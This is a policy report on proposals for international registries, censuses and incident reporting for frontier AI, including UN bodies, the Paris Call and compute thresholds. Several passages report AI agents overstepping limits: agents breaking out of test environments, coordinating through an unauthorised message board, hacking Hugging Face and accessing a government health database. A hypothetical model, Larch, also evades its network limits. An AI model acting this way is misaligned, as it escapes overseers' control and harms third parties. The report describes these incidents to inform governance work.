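# Proposals for an international registry or census of frontier AI, and the obstacles to building one

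## What a registry, a census and an incident system would do

An international registry or census of frontier AI would give governments a shared record of who builds the most advanced AI models, what the models can do, what has gone wrong with them, and how much work goes into making them safe. No worldwide record of this kind exists. The European Union has a register for certain high-risk systems, and a few research bodies keep databases of AI failures, but each has different criteria for what to include.

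Calls for common incident reporting grew in 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked for accurate and rapid systems to report and classify them. More than 20 leaders made a similar request and raised the idea of a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By then the UN had spent three years developing its own AI governance, beginning with an advisory body in 2023, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026).

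### Frontier models and where they come from

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model produces useful text, images or code. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The models that qualify therefore change each year, and each law defines the category differently. The organisation that trains a model is its developer. People use the model as part of an AI system, which also includes the software, tools and permissions through which the model acts. The deployer, the firm that puts a system into service, is often a different company from the developer and may be in a different country.

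Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It matters for record-keeping because outsiders can estimate it. The research group Epoch AI estimates it from a developer's hardware and how long it ran, or by counting the operations that a model's design and data imply; where neither is possible, it infers a figure from test scores. Outsiders' knowledge of other basic facts depends on what developers choose to publish. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

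Developers also differ in whether they publish a model's weights. Some keep them and let customers use the model over the internet, so a register entry for such a closed model identifies a firm that can switch it off. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The register entry for an open-weight model therefore identifies the firm that released it but not the people running copies.

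Very few countries produce these models. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, was published on 1 July 2026. It attributes 59 notable AI models in 2025 to institutions in the United States, 35 to China and 13 to everywhere else. The co-chair speaking for Costa Rica gave the same figures on 7 July at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The Panel took the figures from Stanford HAI, which took them from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand.

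Epoch AI adds a model to its list if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or is widely cited, so "notable" is a looser category than "frontier". Stanford HAI warns that the dataset "is not a census of all AI models". The national figures add up to 107, although the list held 102 models, presumably because a model counts once for every country where one of its authors works. The 13 from "everywhere else" are eight from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, which the list counts separately from China.

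The totals also changed after the year they covered had ended. An earlier version of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), used the list as of 12 February and listed 50 American models, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. By 22 April, the American total had risen by nine.

Even so, the figures show that AI development is concentrated. Companies alone produced 93 of the 102 models, led by OpenAI (20), Google (14) and Alibaba (11). The Panel reports that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. A register of developers could therefore be short. An incident system would need to cover many more places, since more than a billion people use conversational AI every week and failures can happen wherever they live.

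### Three kinds of record

A registry has one entry for each named item. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a central government database of frontier models, to which developers would report before releasing a model to the public. An entry would give the developer's details, the model's size and training compute, the amount and origin of its training data, an outline of its design, the security around it, the results of the developer's own tests, and whether the weights are open. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. The registry would therefore identify each model's developer and record what that developer has declared about the model.

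Some registries list AI systems instead of models. The EU's registry records that a system exists and who provides it, according to the legal study *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The study proposes also tying each registered AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) to a legal person who is responsible for what it does.

A census counts everything of one kind at a given time and publishes totals, such as the number of frontier models, computing clusters or people working on safety, without needing to name them. It must be complete within a stated boundary on a stated date. Epoch AI's list is useful but incomplete, so it is not a census. Anyone with a complete registry can produce a census by adding up the entries. The entries can't be recovered from the totals, which might make a census easier for a secretive government to accept.

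An incident system adds a row each time an AI system leads to harm. Some also record near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each maintain such a database. Stanford HAI reported 362 documented incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The rise could mean that AI failed more often, that more people used it, or that journalists and researchers looked harder for failures. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many systems are in use, which only a census could establish.

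No known official proposal uses the term AI "census". Governments and experts speak of registries, observatories, panels and incident reporting. "Census" describes the combined count these would produce if someone made their counts complete and comparable.

### One model, from training to failure

Suppose a company trains a frontier model, Larch, from January to April. During a test in April, Larch gets around a limit on its network access, and staff stop the run before it causes harm. The company releases Larch in June. In September, a logistics firm in a second country builds it into software that places and cancels orders. In November, that software wrongly cancels a hospital's medicine deliveries for two days, and patients receive treatment late. The table follows the registry design of McKernon and colleagues, in which the duty to register begins just before release. Actual laws vary.

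| Date | Registry of models | Census (taken 31 December) | Incident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April: training and the failed test | No entry yet | No count yet | A near miss, if the system accepts those |
| June: release | New entry: developer, size, training compute, data, test results, security | No count yet | No entry |
| September: logistics firm adopts Larch | No new row; a registry of systems would add one, naming the firm | No count yet | No entry |
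| November: cancelled deliveries | A correction, at the latest at the next half-yearly review | No count yet | A report: date, place, harm, the system and the model inside it; the cause once somebody finds it |
| 31 December | Entry stands | One more model for the developer's country; one more incident in the year's total | Report stays open until the investigation ends |

The registry has no entry for Larch during its first months. A developer might already be using a model inside the company at that stage, and the April test shows that something can go wrong during internal use too. Requiring registration at the start of training would cover this period, but the registry would then include entries for unfinished models.

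The November incident poses a different problem, because the logistics firm knows what happened, the developer is better placed to find out why, and they answer to different governments. If both file a report, the world total may count one event twice, much as Epoch AI's national figures count some models twice. If only the logistics firm files, and its report names its own product without mentioning Larch, nobody in a third country running Larch under another brand will learn that the warning applies to them. Preventing these problems requires a single identifier for the model, issued at registration, that every later report has to quote.

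If the company had published Larch's weights, the model would be even harder to trace, because the logistics firm could have downloaded a copy and retrained it without telling anyone. The Panel points out that such retraining can weaken or remove a model's safeguards and that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them. The registry would still show the test results from June, which would no longer describe how the altered copy behaves.

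### What advocates expect from a record

The oldest argument for a registry concerns responsibility. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, observed that only the companies developing large models knew what they were building or how they tested it, and that the public could not tell who was working on the next ones. They compared registering models to registering corporations. McKernon and colleagues extend the comparison by explaining that a company that registers has to name an agent who can accept legal papers, and that a lawsuit or public enforcement action cannot begin without one.

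Hadfield and colleagues would also make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to buy its services, so that customers would ask for proof of registration and help enforce the rule. They expect honest firms to comply and the others to draw attention to themselves by not registering. Not registering would expose a firm less than it seems, because someone has to discover the firm by other means before its absence from the register can count against it.

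McKernon and colleagues expect registries to speed the exchange of information across borders when an AI system causes an unforeseen incident, and to help governments coordinate their response. They also expect better forecasts, since successive entries on compute and test results would let officials see where capabilities are heading. Registries would also support later rules. A legislature that wants to license models for use in, say, running the power grid must first be able to identify those models, which is why Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundation for licensing where the public comes to want it.

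Both proposals are for national registries. McKernon and colleagues want theirs to follow international standards so that national records are compatible, but someone would still have to combine them into an international record. The two proposals agree, but they are not independent opinions, because Hadfield is an author of both and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the later one.

### Why a record alone may change little

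Registering a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous. McKernon and colleagues advise against attaching licences or compulsory standards to the registry, and Hadfield and colleagues wrote that registration need not impose any other substantive duty at first. They reason, sensibly, that a light burden makes compliance more likely and leaves room for innovation. But any gain in safety then has to come from someone who reads the record and has the power to act on it.

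In each of the precedents that McKernon and colleagues cite, the register serves an authority that can carry out its own checks and refuse permission. The US Food and Drug Administration's registers support a system in which regulators approve products before sale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the manufacturers of the products on its list. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens face inspections and background checks, and EU law requires special authorisation for the most worrying chemicals. An AI registry without such powers would be closer to the register of companies, which makes firms easier to sue but is not expected to make them honest.

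There is little direct evidence to settle the matter. The Panel catalogued instruments for governing AI and judged the evidence of their real-world effectiveness "thin". It also found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A registry of developers' own declarations would organize that data but would not make it more independent.

Advocates can fairly reply that no government can regulate, inspect or contact a developer it has never heard of. A record is therefore close to a precondition for any of this, which is much easier to defend than the idea that a record protects anyone by itself. That idea is somewhat more plausible for incident reports. If the November report on Larch reaches another hospital's supplier in time, the supplier can switch off automatic cancellations the same day, without a regulator.

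Whoever builds such a record has to decide its scope (which models, systems and events it covers), what each entry contains, who must file and how soon, how filings are checked, and who may see them. Enough states must also take part, or the record could fail even if everything else is settled. American and Chinese institutions account for 94 of the 107 national credits in the 2025 figures, so a world register without those two countries would miss most of what it was meant to list.

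## Proposals made at the United Nations and elsewhere

The first proposals for a worldwide record came from academics, who wanted a list of important AI systems and a database of failures. Governments have since taken up the idea of a database but not the list. In autumn 2026, heads of government signed two texts on frontier AI, the Finnish-Norwegian call of September and the Paris Call of November. In both, they asked for shared information about serious incidents but not for a list of existing models.

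### The academics' designs

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. Three of the observatory's six tasks would produce records.

It would keep a standardised global database of incidents. Each report would describe the AI system's purpose, use, training and evaluation, so that a reader in another country might connect the failure with the model behind it. It would also keep a registry of "crucial AI systems", chosen by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. It would also bring together scattered figures on spending, location and use. This comes close to a census, although Mulgan and colleagues do not use the word.

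A registry that selected systems by their social effects rather than their capability would include a fairly simple program that screens millions of benefit claims. It would not have listed Larch, the invented model in the earlier example, when the model got around its network limits, because only its developer was using it then.

The observatory would hold the records, with governments, scientific bodies and universities among its members. Mulgan and colleagues proposed no duty to report. They hoped to persuade the large companies to cooperate, and suggested incentives modelled on the generous American ones for employees who report wrongdoing, which could bring in facts that a company had left out. Nobody set up the observatory. The UN's Scientific Panel now produces a yearly report roughly similar to another of the observatory's six tasks, an annual report on the state of AI, but nothing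 at the UN has succeeded the proposed registry or incident database.

Scientists from China and the West asked for registration more directly in September 2024, at a meeting in Venice of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states' AI safety authorities to commit to "model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires, and contingency plans". A tripwire is a warning sign, agreed in advance, that obliges somebody to act. An international body would bring the national authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of these measures.

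Under this plan each country would presumably keep its own list, since the scientists did not specify whether the international body would hold a combined one. Each government would promise the others that it would make its developers report to it. If a state broke that promise, the scientists suggested, other countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. None of the later proposals repeats this idea. The scientists also wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for research into verification, so that one state could eventually check another's declarations of large training runs. A record with such declarations would include Larch from January, five months before its release.

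The Venice statement had no official standing, and governments have not created the body it describes. It remains the clearest request for model registration backed by scientists from both leading AI countries.

### The UN advisory body

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI asked for much less in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published the same month. The UN had formed the body in October 2023 with experts who served as individuals. The body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. It concluded that only the UN could offer every country a seat.

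The advisory body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and skills, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. A UN press release described the measures as including "light institutional mechanisms".

Two of the recommendations involve records. At the policy dialogue, which was to meet twice a year, states would voluntarily share significant incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their agencies to respond. That threshold is so high that the two days of cancelled medicine deliveries in the Larch example would probably fall below it, as would any near miss. The standards exchange would maintain a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems. A registry of models would eventually need such a list, because comparing test results from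 two countries is of little use if each country measured something different.

None of the seven recommendations is for a list of models or developers, or for an international agency. The contents list of the UN edition includes "An international AI agency?" under a heading for reflections on institutional models. The advisory body complained that compliance with AI rules "often rests on voluntarism", but its only provision for incident reports was voluntary. The most likely reason is that its members wanted recommendations that every UN member could accept. A compulsory register would have needed a treaty, or at least the consent of the few states where the developers are.

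### What resolution 79/325 created

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the proposed scientific panel and policy dialogue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and publishes a yearly summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Both mandates are limited to non-military AI.

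Neither body can require anyone to provide data. The resolution gives the Panel no power to demand documents from a company or a state, and the General Assembly could not have required companies to provide them. The Panel has to work from what others publish or volunteer, as it did for its count of notable models.

The Panel also relies on public information when it looks at incidents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environment in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The breach was already public, and the Panel would have had no means of finding out about it if the companies had kept quiet.

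The Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, produced one specific request about records. Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session on safe AI, proposed what she called minimal viable interoperability, in which countries would keep their own laws but make their terms and documents similar enough for others to use. According to the UN transcript, she wanted progress before the 2027 Dialogue in shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, interoperable incident reporting and ways of testing models in many languages. The proposal included no central database or duty to file, because each country would go on collecting reports under its own rules.

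Two speakers at the same session had tried to connect different countries' rules. An adviser to the Japanese government had compared a code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, with a framework from Southeast Asian countries, and found that they agreed far more than they conflicted. A speaker from the Indian technology company Infosys said that his company had built an AI model to translate between sets of rules, but that it had difficulty with words such as "transparency". In one international standard, the word means that a developer can explain what a model does, while under the EU's AI Act it means that the developer can produce logs and other evidence. The two results are compatible because broad principles agree more easily than the detailed requirements under them. Incident reports consist of details, so Costa Rica's request is harder to carry out than it sounds.

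*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, lists four areas in which the Dialogue's overall co-chairs saw agreement emerging: the promise of AI for development and its wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights with special attention to children, and the need for cooperation. Incident reporting is not among them. The closest the summary comes to Costa Rica's request is a phrase in the fourth area about "inclusive and interoperable approaches", with no date attached. This fits the description of the Dialogue that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had given that morning. He told delegates that it was not a top-down platform and that its role was to help countries learn from one another.

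### After the summer's breaches

By September, governments had a more pressing reason to ask about incidents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. On 23 September, Australia's Prime Minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The public learned of each incident because a company or a politician chose to announce it. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's General Assembly, up from five statements four years earlier.

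Finland and Norway published their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

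The word "mandatory" applies to the tests. The signatories did not specify who would have to report an incident, how soon or to whom. In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, Garekar (2026) described the call as one for binding international oversight, but the signatories called only for exploring an institution. The last request implies some sort of list, without saying so, because calling a meeting about a model that has crossed a threshold requires knowing that the model exists and how it performed.

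Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. By late October the signatories were 22 countries and the Commission, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The United States, China, France, Britain and South Korea did not sign at the launch. In the 2025 figures for notable models, the 20 original countries had two of the 107 national credits, one for Canada and one for Singapore.

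Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting, and the United States and China took opposing positions. The three best-known speakers all wanted some form of incident reporting. Bengio made the broadest request, for a common definition and a shared mechanism. Altman also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another about newly discovered weaknesses, according to Xinhua. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for a notification system for incidents "significant to global security", which would exclude most incidents that affect ordinary users. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the capabilities of frontier models.

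Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, made the most demanding request. He suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an AI agent did. A trace can show how a failure happened, while a short report may give only the company's account of it. A trace can also contain customers' data and details of a weakness that others have yet to fix, so this would be the hardest of the four requests to carry out publicly. In the published account, none of the four speakers asked for a registry of models.

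### Singapore's three ideas and the scientists' letter

Singapore put forward three ideas within five weeks, each smaller than the last. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty, like the UN's climate treaty, that lays down principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the detailed duties for later. Garekar reported that Balakrishnan also suggested the world might need an institution to set technical standards for AI, citing the agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy as examples.

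Balakrishnan did not propose any particular record, and Singapore offered the treaty as an idea to explore, without a draft. Unlike the other autumn proposals, a treaty could legally require states to file information, as the climate treaty requires its members to report their emissions. But such treaties usually take years to negotiate, and they bind only the states that join.

On 12 October, Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). An auditor would need a list of what to audit, so this idea also depends on a registry that nobody has explicitly proposed.

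Singapore's third idea, also from Wong, was small enough to start without a treaty. At an online meeting of leaders that Finland and Norway held on 28 October, he proposed a voluntary pilot programme for reporting AI failures, using aviation as his model. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and see what worked before considering anything larger.

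The pilot would differ from most other proposals in who reports incidents. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures and near misses, many of which existing reporting rules do not cover. Participation would be voluntary, and countries could protect security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway announced afterwards that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They gave no timetable and did not say in their statement whether the pilot would go ahead.

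In an open letter on 13 October, more than 400 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to standardise containment (the barriers that keep a model from reaching systems outside its test environment) and record containment failures. According to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026), they recommended that every security incident involving such a failure be reported to this body and eventually made public. Evan Solomon, a Canadian minister, had recently floated a similar idea, an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and have mechanisms for reporting incidents, but neither body exists.

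The letter's proposal and Wong's pilot would each cover a different part of the Larch story. Larch arguably breached its containment in April when it got around its network limits, even though staff stopped it in time. The scientists' body would probably want that report, and only the developer could supply it. The hospital's missing medicines in November involved no containment failure. Under Wong's pilot, the logistics firm or the hospital could report them without waiting for the developer to agree that its model was at fault. If only one of the proposals were adopted, the record would cover either escapes during testing or failures in use, and would not be a full count of incidents.

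### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November is the only one of these texts that both governments and frontier developers have signed. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the version the Dutch government published the next day, lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

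The list was still changing. An earlier version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists only six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists four civil society organisations and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. Both versions refer to an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch one mentions verification.

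The signatories' firmest promise was to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which might hold test methods, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. They did not name an organisation to run the repository or a date for it to open. Separately, developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. If these commitments were kept, outsiders could assemble a partial list of frontier models from the published results. The list would omit any model whose developer had not signed or had judged the findings too sensitive to publish.

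The signatories were more cautious about incidents. They said they were committed to information sharing and early warning in general. More specifically, they recognised "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements", so that governments and companies classify incidents in the same way and quickly share information on serious ones. This covers cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system and important warning signs of serious harm, which should include some near misses. They also saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", wording that a government could keep to while doing very little.

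*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. The complaint is justified on incident reporting, because the text sets no deadline, no penalty and no threshold above which an incident must be reported. The call is still more useful than its list of governments suggests. The nine states that signed account for only three of the 107 national credits in the 2025 figures, but OpenAI, which also signed, produced more of that year's notable models than any other company. The next two largest producers, Google and Alibaba, have not signed.

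### Proposals for 2027

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In July he had told the Geneva Dialogue that frontier systems needed common baselines and common methods for verifying them, according to a co-chair's account in a UN transcript. The request leaves open whether a framework would include a register or incident reports. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be in office for most of the year he allowed.

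After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI rules to the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek this compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

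The United States and China both belong to the G20, but neither is on the published lists of signatories to the autumn's two texts. Britain would therefore be negotiating with the two countries that produce most of the notable models. That makes the compact's membership more ambitious than the Paris Call's, and a detailed agreement probably harder to reach. The agenda again includes disclosure of incidents but not a list of models.

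### What people proposed, signed and built

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What the record would contain | Who would hold it | Duty to report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Observatory, 2023 | Important AI systems; incidents; general figures on AI | The observatory | None specified | Nobody set it up |
| Venice statement, 2024 | Models; incidents | National authorities, apparently | Yes, through national rules | Scientists' statement only |
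| UN advisory body, 2024 | Very large incidents; definitions and standards | A UN dialogue and a standards exchange | No | The Dialogue exists but keeps no incident record |
| Costa Rica, July 2026 | Incidents, in compatible formats | Each country | Left to each country | Not among the co-chairs' four areas |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | Serious safety incidents | Not specified | Not specified | Signed; expert talks to follow |
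| Security Council speakers, September 2026 | Incidents; agent traces (Delangue) | Not specified | For traces only | Requests only |
| Singapore's framework convention, September 2026 | Not specified | Possibly a new institution | A treaty could impose one | An option to explore |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Containment failures | A new international body | Every such incident should go to the body | Open letter only |
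| Wong's pilot, October 2026 | Failures and near misses, from users too | Participating countries | No | No announced start |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Evaluation findings; serious incidents | Not specified | No enforceable duty | Signed; no announced repository |
| Guterres's request, November 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | One-year target |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Risks and incidents | Not specified | Not specified | Britain's plan for the 2027 G20 |

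Only the proposals in the first two rows call for a list of systems or models. Incident reporting has much wider support, perhaps partly because it is easier to agree to. A state can promise to share serious incidents without revealing anything until one happens, and it can then dispute whether the event was serious. Registration would require every developer to disclose information immediately, including those with no incidents to report.

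Without a list of models, any of these incident schemes could have the problem in the Larch example, where a report names a product but not the model inside it. Wong's pilot and Costa Rica's request come closest to addressing this, since both begin with agreement on what a report contains. Adding a field for the underlying model at that stage would take little effort.

Much less operates across borders than has been proposed. The closest thing to an international filing system for developers is the reporting scheme of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that produced the code of conduct in the Japanese comparison. Organisations describe in their own words how they identify and manage the risks of advanced AI. By February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Filing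 is voluntary, and the reports cover an organisation's practices, so a company can take part without listing its models.

Digital Watch reported that Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, spoke at the same February event about an "emerging" incident-reporting framework from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. He said coordinated transparency and incident reporting were among the most important safety infrastructure to develop. The United States and China have also agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Government testing bodies already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris signatories want it to help make test results comparable. These arrangements could all supply information to a global registry if states wanted one. As of early December 2026, no developer has to file an entry with an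 international body.

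## Which AI systems would have to be registered

Whether a registry covers a developer's work depends on the unit, meaning what each entry describes, and on the reporting threshold, which excludes the thousands of small models that pose little risk.

### Models, systems and training runs

The model is the obvious unit to register, and McKernon and colleagues chose it. A single entry can serve every country where companies build products on the same model. But a model's abilities depend partly on how people run it, since tools, extra software and running many copies together all add abilities. A registry of large models would also leave out small ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, asked whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are really less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing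 to train.

Registering AI systems would show what tools and permissions each one has. In the Larch example, the entry would show that the logistics firm's software could cancel hospital orders. But every product built on a model would need its own entry, which would make the number of entries hard to manage. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, as a warning about rules based on how AI is used. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. The EU limits the number of entries by registering only certain high-risk systems.

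A registry could also list training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies notify their government before starting a very large run, because people often learn what a model can do only after training it, when it could already have caused harm or been stolen. In 2024, only a few companies could carry out such runs, once or twice a year. However, an entry made before training describes a plan, and it goes out of date when the developer retrains the model. Belfield conceded that the proposal would be much less compelling if larger runs stopped producing better models or if better algorithms made larger runs unnecessary.

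### The case for registering developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies rather than models, because companies change more slowly. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already adjust their models almost weekly. If future models keep learning while people use them, there may be no finished version to register.

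As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted a rule for any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover all of the company's activities, including models it never releases and dangers not tied to any particular model, such as a spy stealing a training method or the company quietly abolishing its safety committee. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions, and contrast them with drug makers, which need approval for each product. Unlike a pill that has left the factory, a sound bank product can become risky overnight if the bank fails.

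This is a strong case for making developers responsible for filing, but a weaker one for listing only developers, because a hospital could not use a list of companies to find out which model is inside its supplier's software. A spending test would also miss a laboratory that builds a powerful model cheaply. It would be sensible for each developer to register and list its models under its own entry.

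California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, already applies to developers based on the models they train. Anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" counts as a frontier developer, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation that would also bind developers, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

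### How a compute threshold works

Most laws and proposals identify frontier models by their training compute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that compute is an attractive measure because it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and officials can measure and verify it fairly easily. A compute threshold also exempts small developers automatically, because training a model above it is so expensive.

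For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

The formula C ≈ 6ND estimates training compute in FLOP (C) from the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens in the training data (D). Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

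Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure and rates it as a high-precision estimate.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. Each chip had a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and achieved half of it, so the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

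That is also roughly where EU law begins to apply. Under the guidelines, a model is probably "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The company that puts the model on the market (the "provider") must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

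California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU's threshold but only 38% of California's. Models released in the EU before August 2025, including this one, have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

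The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. A company that used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

### Where the measure fails

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed that same month. Epoch AI thinks it was probably below even the EU's lower threshold.

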